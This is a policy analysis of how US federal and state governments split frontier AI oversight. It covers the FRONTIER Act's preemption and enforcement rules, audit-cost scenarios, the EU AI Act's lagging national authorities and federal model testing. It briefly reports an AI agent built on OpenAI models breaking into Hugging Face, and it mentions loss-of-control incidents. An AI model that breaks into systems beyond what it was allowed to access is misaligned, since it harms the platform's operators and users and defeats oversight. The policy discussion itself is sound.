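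The National Governors Association went further towards a federal lead on 22 November. It proposed that the federal government oversee AI risks of national and international scope, while states govern how people use AI in the areas they already regulate, as PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports. Under that division, the federal government would be responsible for most of the catastrophic risks in SB 53. A bipartisan group of governors was thus willing to offer some of what the administration had tried to obtain by threats, but Congress would first have to pass a law covering those risks.

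## What role should a federal frontier AI law leave to the states?

A federal frontier AI law can let states enforce its rules without letting them write their own. Under the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, state attorneys general could enforce federal duties that increase with a developer's size, but states could not add duties on the same subjects.

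| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire a compliance auditor every year, and register with the Commerce Department |
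| Very large | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Also retain a licensed outside body, which judges at least every six months whether the safeguards are adequate |

In several respects the bill is stronger than the three state frontier laws. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. Small frontier developers could also owe penalties. The revenue threshold for large developers is much lower too. A lab that spent $2 billion on AI development and earned only $100 million over three years would count as large under the bill, but not in California. States would therefore give up their power in exchange for real federal duties on developers, which the moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 did not include.

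### What a state attorney general could do

Under the FRONTIER Act, a state attorney general's part would go like this:

1. **Opt in.** The attorney general signs up with the Commerce Department. One sign-up covers incident and risk reports, and another covers the outside bodies' assessments.
2. **Receive reports.** These include incident reports, large developers' summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and assessments of very large developers. An outside body may also refer a violation directly to the attorney general.
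3. **Notify federal officials.** Before suing, the attorney general sends the U.S. Attorney General a written notice and a copy of the complaint. In a case about reporting or transparency, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security gets them too. If there is no time for advance notice, the attorney general can send it on the day of filing.
4. **Sue.** The state can seek an injunction and up to $1 million per violation, and each day that a violation continues counts as another violation. The U.S. Attorney General may join the case and appeal.
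5. **Give way.** If the U.S. Attorney General has already sued over a violation, a state cannot start its own case about it. If the federal suit comes second, the court pauses the state's case on the violations that overlap. The state can resume if the court dismisses the federal case without a binding decision on the merits.

Ohio has no frontier AI law, so opting in would give its attorney general new powers. In California, opting in would let the attorney general seek larger penalties. If a developer filed an incident report 30 days late, the state could ask for $30 million under the federal act, compared with at most $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

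The bill's rule that a state's lawsuit must give way to a federal one is a weakness. Suppose California spends a year investigating a developer and sues for $30 million, and the U.S. Attorney General then sues over the same violations and settles for $1 million. California could resume its case only if the settlement didn't count as a binding decision on the merits, a phrase the bill doesn't define. A right to object to the settlement in court would give the state some protection.

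States would also depend on the Commerce Department to let them opt in. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks and on licensing the outside bodies. The Under Secretary "may" also write rules for the states' opt-in, but the bill sets no deadline for those rules or for passing on incident reports. A report that reaches Ohio three weeks late could still support a lawsuit, but it would be of little use to an engineer at a water plant.

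In the water-utility case, the company would have to report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Once it discovered an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction. Telling only the FBI might satisfy that requirement. A state's attorney general could opt in to receive the report, but the state's emergency managers could not, and nobody would have to warn the dozen states.

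### Who could switch a model off?

Only the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model, and even the president could not restrict one on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk by any other route. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but wouldn't need her agreement. A first order could last up to 45 days, and it could take effect before the developer had been heard if the danger was too imminent to wait for a hearing. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, and it could be renewed on new findings.

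SB 53 gives nobody this power, so the bill would fill a large gap. Giving the power to one office also makes sense because a model runs on servers in many places, the evidence may be classified, and fifty state officials could issue contradictory orders. Anthropic's rival draft bill also leaves states out of the decision. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

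A state could still protect its own systems. Ohio could order its water utilities to disconnect their controls from the internet, because that order would regulate the utilities and not the developer. But Ohio would need to know about the danger first, so a law that creates a single federal decision-maker should also require the federal government to warn the states.

### What states would give up

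Section 9 of the bill bars states and cities from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for people and businesses that use AI, their protections for children, and control over their own governments' AI.

The bill thus combines facilitation with coercion, but a state that declines the enforcement role still loses its power to legislate. A willing state could only enforce rules that the federal government had written, whereas under the federal mining law it could run its own programme. The bill also gives states no money for enforcement, so an attorney general would have to find the staff.

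California could argue that SB 53's duties are not "new", and so not displaced, because SB 53 was already in force when Congress acted. The sponsors clearly intended to displace the law, but a judge would start with the text.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bar on state laws matches "the governance functions the Act occupies". States would then lose power only where the federal government had its own rules, but the Act's text doesn't quite achieve this.

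The bill would require incident reports only for frontier models, but it would bar states from requiring reports of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". Suppose a medical chatbot trained with far less computing power than a frontier model gives patients dangerous advice about doses. No federal rule under the bill would require the developer to report it, and a state might be unable to require a report either. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, warned in July that the bill's wording could reach state laws on AI safety for patients and consumers. The gap could widen because the Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it.

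Another part of the bill overrides state law without mentioning section 9. It would make licensed outside bodies immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Victims therefore couldn't sue a merely careless assessor under state negligence law.

Timing is a more immediate problem. ARI pointed out that the bar on state laws would take effect at once, while the market for outside assessment would take years to develop. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, states would have to stop enforcing their incident-reporting rules that day. The Commerce Department would have until 28 August to set up a system for receiving reports, and large developers would have until March 2028 to publish their frameworks. Congress could avoid this gap by displacing each state duty only when its federal replacement takes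 effect.

### Three versions in six months

Obernolte and Trahan's first attempt was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft released on 4 June. It would have displaced, for three years, any state law specifically targeting the development of AI models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports in that version too.

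| | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Any that specifically target the development of AI models | New duties on developers in three areas | Those less protective than the bill |
| Can a state be stricter on frontier safety? | No | No | Yes |
| When the bar ends | After three years | Never | Depends on the full text |

The June draft reached well beyond frontier safety. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on watermarking AI content. Trade groups for the software and technology industries supported the draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that unions and several consumer groups opposed it, and that Democrats who co-chair a House commission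 on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". On 16 June, 203 legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze. They expected technology companies to use it in court against a wide range of state laws, Broadband Breakfast reports.

A three-year freeze would give supporters of state laws some bargaining power that they wouldn't have under a permanent bar. Federal preemption would stop California from enforcing SB 53 but wouldn't repeal it, so the state could start enforcing it again in the fourth year unless companies persuaded Congress to renew the freeze. The amount of bargaining power would depend on whether the federal duties expired as well. Broadband Breakfast reported in June that they would, while the official summary attached the three-year limit only to the freeze.

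The July bill narrowed the bar and made it permanent. The narrowing won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had objected to the June draft, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In a statement archived by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, called the July version the strongest AI safety proposal to date. ARI still objected, partly because the bar was now permanent.

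Trahan went further on 19 November with an outline that would replace the bar with "floor preemption". Under this approach, according to Broadband Breakfast, more protective state laws would stand and weaker ones would be overridden. By the end of the month she had not released the full text. The revised bill would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte.

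The bill made little progress before the election. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action by September beyond the bill's referral to two committees on the day it was introduced. That month, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They could pass a floor in the House without Republican votes but would need four more votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A floor that becomes law before 2029 will probably need some Republican support even if Trump, who has asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard, agrees to sign it. That gives Trahan a reason to keep negotiating with Obernolte.

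### An audit every three months

Suppose federal law requires a very large developer to have an outside audit every six months, and Illinois raises its own requirement from one audit a year to one every three months. Each audit costs $2 million.

| Federal clause | What happens to the Illinois rule | Audits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Illinois cannot enforce it | 2 |
| Floor | It stands alongside the federal rule | 4 if one audit can satisfy both governments, or 6 if each insists on its own |
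| Conditional preemption | It stands if federal officials approve the Illinois programme | 4 for developers that Illinois oversees, 2 for the others |

Under the ceiling, the developer pays $4 million a year. The July bill would produce this result, though it allows for more frequent assessments. The outside body could decide that a developer's risks were changing fast enough to need one every three months, and the Under Secretary could order an extra one at any time, but Illinois could do neither.

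Under a federal floor, audits cost $8 million if Illinois counts the two federal audits toward the four it requires, and $12 million if it doesn't. Most of the avoidable cost therefore comes from duplication, which Congress could prevent without lowering the standard by requiring states to accept any federal audit that covers the same requirements.

The extra audits would also affect people outside Illinois. Because an auditor examines how the company manages its models, residents of Texas would get whatever safety the extra audits added, and customers there might pay some of the cost. A floor in effect lets the strictest state set the audit frequency for the whole country, which supporters of a ceiling see as the central problem and supporters of a floor may see as the main benefit.

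Under conditional preemption, the Illinois rule would survive if Congress approved any state programme at least as strict as the federal one, but not if it required state programmes to be identical. Congress would also have to decide which states would oversee which developers, because a frontier model, unlike a coal mine, is available everywhere. If each developer answered to the state where it had its headquarters, California would oversee most of them and the Illinois rule would apply to few or none. If each answered to every state where people used its model, the result would be close to a federal floor.

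If Congress left the subject out of the statute, the Illinois rule would probably survive, because a developer can obey both laws by having four audits. Courts would override it only if they found that it obstructed the federal scheme.

### Which law is "more protective"?

A state's audit rule could be stricter than the federal rule on frequency but weaker on depth. For example, Illinois might require an audit every three months that checks only whether the developer followed its own safety framework, while federal law requires one every six months that also judges whether the framework is good enough.

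Neither law is clearly better overall. Illinois's frequent checks would catch a developer that had stopped running its safety tests, while the federal law's deeper review might find that the tests had never been any good. Someone who thinks developers usually keep their promises but promise too little will prefer the federal law. Someone who thinks developers promise enough but don't follow through will prefer Illinois's.

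Comparing the laws one provision at a time is easier. The federal duty would still apply wherever the state's was weaker, so nobody would have to decide which law was better overall. The developer would be checked four times a year on whether it followed its framework, and two of those checks would also assess the framework itself.

Even this method could backfire if Congress displaced every weaker state provision. California requires most incident reports within 15 days, while the July bill allows 72 hours, so California's deadline might be displaced under Trahan's floor. But SB 53 sends reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the federal opt-in is only for attorneys general. Displacing the slower deadline could therefore leave the state's emergency managers with no report. A developer can easily file both reports within 72 hours, so Congress doesn't need to displace the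 California rule. A safer clause would preserve any state duty that a developer can obey together with the federal one.

Some provisions would still require judgement, because a stricter rule isn't always more protective. Few teams may be able to audit a frontier developer, so if Illinois required an audit every three months, they might spend less time on each one. A state might also require developers to publish more about their security, which would inform the public but could help attackers.

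The July bill assigns nobody to make these comparisons, because a ceiling doesn't require them. Under a floor, there are three likely candidates.

The Commerce Department has the technical staff and could decide before a state law took effect. But Trump told the department to list "onerous" state AI laws, and California's experience with car emissions shows the risk of making states get permission from an administration that opposes their rules. A state legislature could certify its own law, though it would rarely conclude that the law fell short.

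Courts are more independent than either, but slow. A developer might refuse an audit in Chicago and another in Albany, and the two judges' rulings might conflict for years before an appeal settled the matter. Congress could reduce the damage by letting the state rule stand until a court ruled against it, and by making the developer prove that the rule weakened protection. The Commerce Department could still give the court its technical opinion. Relying on courts would leave developers uncertain for longer than a ceiling would, but it seems the least bad choice if Congress wants to let states go further.

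### The case for one rule

Matt Schruers, who runs the technology trade group CCIA, says companies need a consistent standard they can follow in all fifty states. At the December panel that Keith covered, he gave the example of online safety laws that require a company to verify users' ages while restricting the information it would need to do so. He added that such conflicts hurt small businesses most and may lead them to withdraw from some states.

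That conflict sounds real, but the FRONTIER Act wouldn't resolve it because it would leave state child safety laws in place. Few small businesses train models with more than 10^26 operations, and the current frontier laws don't contradict one another. Schruers' concern about differing definitions applies better to frontier laws. If Illinois counted a near miss as an incident and New York didn't, a developer would need separate legal advice and perhaps separate records. A common federal definition would help even if federal law set only a floor.

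CCIA's $600 billion estimate of the savings from preemption is much less useful here. According to Broadband Breakfast, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, made the estimate in November 2025, before any of the three frontier laws took effect. The savings appear only if state laws slow AI adoption, faster adoption makes workers more productive, and the extra output produces tax revenue. If state laws slow adoption half as much as Wagener assumed, roughly half of the revenue disappears.

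Wagener expects $561 billion in extra federal revenue. Since federal taxes take roughly 17% of national output, that implies about $3.3 trillion in additional output, or close to 1% of the economy in an average year. All state AI laws together might conceivably cost that much, but the frontier laws could hardly account for much of it. If ten developers each spent $20 million a year complying with them, the total over a decade would be $2 billion. The FRONTIER Act would also leave most other state AI laws in force, so it couldn't produce most of the savings even if Wagener were right.

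Spillovers are a better argument for federal action. Illinois voters can impose costs on a company in San Francisco and its customers in Texas, who had no vote on the Illinois law. Fiefia, who defends state AI laws, agrees that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But lax rules also affect outsiders. If California supervised its developers poorly, people in Ohio could be hurt, and they have no vote in California. A federal floor would protect people from lax state rules, while a ceiling would protect companies and customers from strict ones. The choice depends partly on whether too little or too much oversight would be worse. For catastrophic risk, too little seems worse, provided that the state rules do some good.

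Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, argues that a patchwork of fifty laws could make the United States fall behind China, as MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports. Duties to publish a plan and report incidents seem unlikely to slow a leading developer much, though a state ban on training certain models might. A stronger national security concern is that every office holding a confidential report on a model's weaknesses is another target for foreign spies. The bill already allows some of this risk by letting every state attorney general opt in, so the risk can't be a decisive reason to stop states from collecting reports, but it is a good reason to set federal security standards for the offices that do.

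### The case for state room

States have so far acted faster than Congress. Three have enacted frontier laws while the FRONTIER Act has waited in committee. ARI's president, Brad Carson, describes states as a "backstop" when Congress stalls. Fiefia told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and plans to bring back his Utah bill next session.

A federal agency could move faster than either. The bill would require the Under Secretary to review the rules for safety frameworks at least once a year, whereas some state legislatures meet for only a few months. But an agency can leave a rule unchanged for years, and the bill would still prevent states from acting. A ceiling would be easier to defend if it lapsed whenever the Under Secretary missed a deadline for updating the rules.

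Fiefia also calls states "laboratories of democracy". States can test whether a frontier AI rule is workable, but researchers can't measure its effect on safety by comparing states. If an Illinois audit leads a developer to fix its security, the developer will presumably fix it for everyone, including people in Indiana. Within two years, Illinois audits could still show what an audit costs, how often auditors find broken promises, and whether enough qualified auditors exist. Congress has little evidence on any of these, and a federal ceiling enacted in 2027 would stop the Illinois program before its first audit.

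The last argument for state involvement is that states can enforce the law when the U.S. Attorney General doesn't, whether because of a staff shortage or because the president is friendly with the company involved. Companies reply that fifty state attorneys general can interpret the same words differently and that some will sue for publicity. The July bill handles this fairly well, since the states would all enforce one federal statute and the U.S. Attorney General could join any case to argue for a consistent interpretation.

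But letting states enforce federal rules can't fully replace their power to set stricter ones. If the Under Secretary set very low minimum requirements for safety frameworks, even a determined state attorney general could only make developers meet those. Butler suggested at the same panel that a strong enough federal law could provide a common standard. States would then have less reason to add to it, and companies might get most of the uniformity they want without a federal ceiling on state rules.

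## What does the European Union's AI Act show about uneven national capacity?

The European Union ordered its members to set up offices to supervise AI, which Congress cannot order American states to do. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, required all 27 national governments to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. Fifteen months later, 16 of them had not finished.

EU members are sovereign countries that can leave the Union, which American states cannot do, so the comparison between them is limited. While they belong, members must by law carry out EU legislation, including laws they voted against. The anti-commandeering rule, by contrast, lets American states refuse to administer a federal programme. The AI Act therefore gives some idea of what would happen if Congress could order every state to open an AI office.

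### Who supervises what

The Act distinguishes general-purpose models from systems, the finished products that companies build on them, such as chatbots or tools that rank job applicants. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises providers of general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most systems, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

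Frontier models were therefore Brussels's responsibility from the start. Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties to address "systemic risks", including chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate providers, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

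In *Printz*, Justice Breyer cited the EU's practice of relying on member governments to carry out its laws. The EU followed that practice for most AI products but not for frontier models.

National authorities can remotely monitor the systems they supervise, demand documentation, data sets and source code, order corrections and penalise companies. Each member state must name at least two kinds of authority, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). A notifying authority approves the organisations that check high-risk systems before sale, and a market surveillance authority polices the systems on the market. A state with several market surveillance authorities must choose one as its contact point.

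### Counting the late states

Most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline, according to the study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. The table's first figure comes from ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025), the second from the Commission's list and the third from the independent tracker artificialintelligenceact.eu. The last comes from Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek report of figures the Commission had confirmed.

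| Date | States out of 27 | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2025 | 7 | Supervisory authorities on the Commission's official list |
| April 2026 | 8 | Contact points on the Commission's list, three of them awaiting final adoption |
| 17 June 2026 | 9 | Both kinds of authority |
| 9 November 2026 | 11 | All states except the 16 with no authority or only a provisional decision |

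Six or seven states probably met the deadline. By November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia still had no authority, and ten other governments had made provisional decisions that needed formal approval.

The counts use different criteria, so the small increases may not all be real. ECO News included Spain in September 2025 because the country had created a new agency and notified the Commission. Seven months later, the Commission's list still marked Spain's decision as awaiting final adoption. None of the counts covers staff or funding, so an authority with two employees would count the same as one with 200.

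### Why were they late?

Germany's draft law of September 2025 gave the main role to its Federal Network Agency, but the government first had to consult the Länder (federal states), according to Technology's Legal Edge. In Estonia, the justice and digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, partly blamed the EU for amending its AI legislation in the meantime, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*.

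People outside the national governments gave other reasons. Before the deadline, Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, warned that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing AI specialists to companies that paid far more, according to PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act*. Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule* reports that a coalition of 31 groups blamed the Commission because they thought its unresponsiveness had made governments hesitate.

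A shortage of money doesn't explain the pattern well. Austria and Belgium are rich countries and had no authority in November 2026, while Cyprus, Latvia and Lithuania all had confirmed contact points by April. Hiring people who can examine an AI system costs much more than giving the job to an existing regulator, which costs little, so Zenner's warning probably applies more to how well the authorities will work than to why governments were slow to name them.

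Some governments may have lacked commitment. Hungary passed a law allowing the police to use facial recognition at Pride events, which legal experts said the AI Act prohibits. A government in that position has an obvious reason not to appoint a regulator quickly.

The threat behind the deadline was also weak. The Commission can start an infringement procedure against a late state, and the case can end up in the EU's Court of Justice. But the Court generally fines a state in such a case only after the state has ignored an earlier judgment, so any fine could be years away. Germany suggested a later deadline or a pause before infringement cases, and Ireland asked for the idea to be considered further, according to the Council of the EU's *(Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), a collection of national comments. In November, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, was still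 asking the Commission to begin formal proceedings.

Member states that were behind schedule also benefited from a postponement. The AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July. It moved the main rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for systems in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The postponement may have been sensible, since many countries had nobody to enforce the rules. But as with REAL ID, governments that waited got more time and may expect the same in future.

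### Ireland and Estonia

Ireland appointed its authorities four days before the deadline. Mondaq's *Ireland Adopts Distributed Model For AI Oversight* lists ten of them, including the central bank, the data protection regulator, the railway regulator and two government ministers. In September 2025, the government announced five more, among them the media regulator and the health service, and claimed that Ireland was one of the few EU countries fully ready to enforce the Act, according to Euronews (2025).

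That claim was too favorable, because the five additional bodies still needed a legal amendment before they could use the Act's powers. Ireland also needed an act of parliament to create its planned National AI Office, which would share technical experts among all 15 bodies. In April 2026, a minister was still serving as the national contact point.

Ireland's approach puts AI systems under regulators who know the industries that use them. A railway regulator already understands signalling and knows the train companies, while a new AI agency would have to learn about both. But the railway regulator may have nobody who can test a model, so much depends on the shared experts. Ireland met the formal requirements of the deadline before it had set up this shared expertise, which is the part most likely to make the system work.

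Estonia had still not completed its arrangements in November 2026, and the Commission was pressing it to act quickly. Pakosta said the necessary decisions could come early in the next parliament's term. Until Estonia finishes the legal work, an official there who suspects that a hiring tool breaks the Act may have no clear authority to demand its source code or fine the company, even though EU law provides for both powers.

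Pakosta would rather have one central authority for the whole EU, so a threat to supervise Estonia's AI companies from Brussels would probably not make her act faster.

### What help did Brussels offer?

The European AI Board was ready first, and the European Commission's *EU rules on governance start to apply* (2025) described it as "fully operational" on the eve of the deadline. According to Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), the Board has one representative from each member state and advises governments and the Commission on applying the Act consistently. National market surveillance authorities also work together under it. The Board can help a regulator interpret the Act, but it cannot order a government that missed the deadline to appoint one.

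The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026, ten months after member states were supposed to have their authorities in place. The panel focuses on general-purpose AI but also advises national authorities. It had held its first meeting by late July.

Member states may have to pay for the panel's advice. The Omnibus simplified the system by setting their fees at the rate the Commission pays, but poor countries with few specialists of their own, which have the most to gain from the panel, may still be the least able to afford it. If an expert's work on one case cost €20,000, for example, that might be trivial for Germany but a large share of a small regulator's budget.

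National authorities may also propose joint investigations with the Commission. If a company sold the same faulty hiring tool in ten countries, one team could examine it and share the results, which could save money. A government without an authority can't take part properly, and such governments are often the ones that most need to share the work.

Countries were further behind on "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies develop and test AI systems under official supervision before selling them. Each country must open at least one. The Omnibus gave governments until 2 August 2027 to do so and let them run one jointly. The Commission may provide technical support, though the Omnibus does not require it to.

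The EU thus issued its order before much of the help was available, as happened with New Zealand's councils. It might have got better results by appointing the panel and opening shared facilities first. Even then, many governments would probably have missed the deadline, because most still had to pass a law or take a formal decision, which outside experts could not do for them.

### What did the Omnibus move to Brussels?

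The AI Office already had a role in supervising systems whose provider had also made the underlying model. The Omnibus made it the only supervisor of most such systems, and extended this to cases where two companies in the same corporate group make the model and the system. It also gave the Office systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. These examples show the new division:

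| Product | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A frontier developer's own chatbot | AI Office |
| A hiring tool from a sister company of the model's developer | AI Office |
| An AI assistant inside a very large search engine | AI Office |
| A hiring tool that an unrelated company builds on the same model | National authority |
| A frontier developer's safety system for a water supply | National authority |

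The last product stays with national authorities because the Omnibus exempts critical infrastructure. It also exempts AI in regulated products, the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border agencies and financial institutions provide. These exemptions generally keep oversight with regulators who already know the field. Employers and other businesses that use an AI system also remain under national supervision, unless they belong to the same group as its provider.

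EU legislators said they wanted more coherent, clear and effective supervision because these systems are so widely used. A single office can examine a chatbot alongside its underlying model, while 27 authorities might reach different conclusions about the same product. The legislators blamed late national authorities for the postponement of the high-risk rules but did not give them as a reason for this transfer, so it would be wrong to describe the transfer as a response to failed national supervision.

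National authorities still have a role in cases the AI Office handles. If one suspects that a frontier developer's chatbot breaks the Act, it can send the Office a reasoned request through its country's contact point. The Office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why. It must also notify a country's authority before restricting or withdrawing a system there. Hungary had no national authority in place to send a reasoned request in November 2026, so the governments slowest to set up authorities have also lost some influence over the Office's decisions.

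The rules for sharing incident reports have a gap like the one in the American state laws. When a provider reports a serious incident with a high-risk system to the AI Office, the Office must promptly inform the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American company has its representative in Dublin and the incident endangers people in Slovakia, the information would go to Ireland under the Omnibus. Slovakia might learn of the incident another way, but this clause doesn't guarantee it, and Slovakia still had no AI authority to receive the information.

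Centralised enforcement still needs capable national authorities, even when they have no power to decide the case. The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, but if the company obstructs the inspection, national authorities must help and call the police if necessary. The Office can also ask a national authority to investigate on its behalf, or borrow the authority's specialists with its consent.

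### What the delays can and cannot prove

The EU never asked national authorities to supervise frontier models, so their delays are not evidence that they would have failed at it. Spain's new agency or Germany's network regulator might have done it well. Governments might also have moved faster if the task had been as urgent as checking whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

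The delays do show that an order guarantees little. The EU had clear legal power and a fixed deadline, and naming an authority is much easier than running a good one. Yet fewer than half of its members had finished 15 months later. If the Supreme Court abandoned the anti-commandeering rule and Congress ordered every state to open an AI office, some states would probably comply quickly, others would announce an office but take years to staff it, and a few would wait to see whether anyone sued.

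The AI Office could supervise frontier developers before every country was ready to do so. It received its enforcement powers in August 2026, when most national governments were still unprepared. If the Act had instead assigned each developer to the country where it had its EU representative, a company with a representative in Austria might have had no supervisor.

It is not yet clear whether the AI Office will supervise well. Its powers took effect shortly after an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained that Europe had responded with silence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and only four months had passed by December.

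The AI Office may also run short of staff. The Omnibus provides for "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process. If the office lacked people who can examine a frontier model, all 27 countries would be affected, whereas understaffing at Austria's regulator doesn't prevent regulators in other countries from doing their work.

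## How do commitment, capacity and authority change the choice?

Whether federal pressure or help suits a state depends on whether the state lacks commitment, capacity or authority, and a state can have any one of these without the other two. A federal threat can make an unwilling state try to apply safety standards, but it can't give the state staff who understand frontier models or the legal right to examine them.

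Vermont's governor might badly want the model in the water-utility case examined but have no staff who can read the logs and no legal authority over a San Francisco company that has never offered the model in Vermont. Another state might have a public university whose researchers could find the break-in within days, but a legislature with no interest in AI and no law that would get them the logs. California has authority over the company, and would still have it if its next governor cared nothing for AI safety and cut the few staff who work on it.

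Vermont is already willing to act, so threatening it wouldn't help. It needs testers and a law that gives someone access to the model. Pressure might persuade the state with the university to act, but its researchers would still need a legal right to see the logs. A federal grant could help California hire investigators under the indifferent governor, if the governor accepted it.

### Staff and money in the states

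California is the easiest state to assess because its law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The governor's 2026-27 budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for the Office of Emergency Services to set up and run the law's reporting system, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). For comparison, the same budget proposed three positions and $668,000 for the Office to help cities and counties plan for pets during evacuations.

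The comparison is a little unfair, since every wildfire involves pets and a critical AI incident may be rare. Two people can also run a reporting form and a secure inbox, but they couldn't work out whether a developer's account of its own model was true. In a crisis they could ask colleagues for help, since the Office has 1,914 positions in the proposed budget and oversees the state's cybersecurity centre.

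A large agency can still struggle with technology. The Office expected to finish moving California to a digital 911 system by 2022, at an estimated five-year cost of $132 million. The state has spent $456.6 million on the system since 2019, mostly on running costs, and the Office now expects to finish in 2030. An incident database is much simpler than a telephone network that handles 25 million emergency calls a year, but the delay and spending raise doubts about whether the Office could quickly build up an AI team by itself.

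California's Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, would get eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year. For comparison, the department asked in the same agenda for three positions and $1.1 million to pursue illegal online gambling, and expected to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. At that rate, the SB 53 money would support two to four cases at once, and probably fewer, because a frontier developer's lawyers and engineers would be harder to deal with than a betting site's. All these figures are proposals that the committee was still considering in March, so they indicate the scale the governor had in mind but don't prove that anyone was hired.

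New York gained legal powers before it had an office to use them. The Department of Financial Services has "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but the law takes effect only in January 2027, and the law firm Davis Polk described the department's new office as "as-yet-unnamed". Still, contributions from large developers make the office's funding less dependent on the state budget. Its parent department already examines banks and insurers, so its staff will know how to question reluctant companies, but not how to test a model.

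The Illinois law also starts in January 2027, so the state's Attorney General had no frontier cases to investigate in 2026. From 2028, developers will pay for part of the capacity Illinois needs by hiring their own auditors, but the Attorney General will still need someone who can judge the quality of the audits.

### The federal testers

The federal government's main team for testing frontier models has the opposite problem from New York's office. It has experts and access to unreleased models, but it cannot require tests or changes. The team, part of the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute under Joe Biden and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By late October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

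In May 2026, the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agreements are renegotiated versions of earlier partnerships. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

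Developers often give the centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A tester who asks an ordinary version for help with a pathogen may get only a refusal, which reveals little about what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Some tests of weapons knowledge require testers to compare a model's answers with government secrets, so a state employee without a security clearance couldn't read the questions or mark the answers.

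No state could easily match that access, but the centre that has it is small. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. California's two SB 53 proposals total $2.8 million, more than a quarter of that. At the $500,000 per specialist assumed earlier, the federal money would pay for 20 people and leave nothing for computers or offices.

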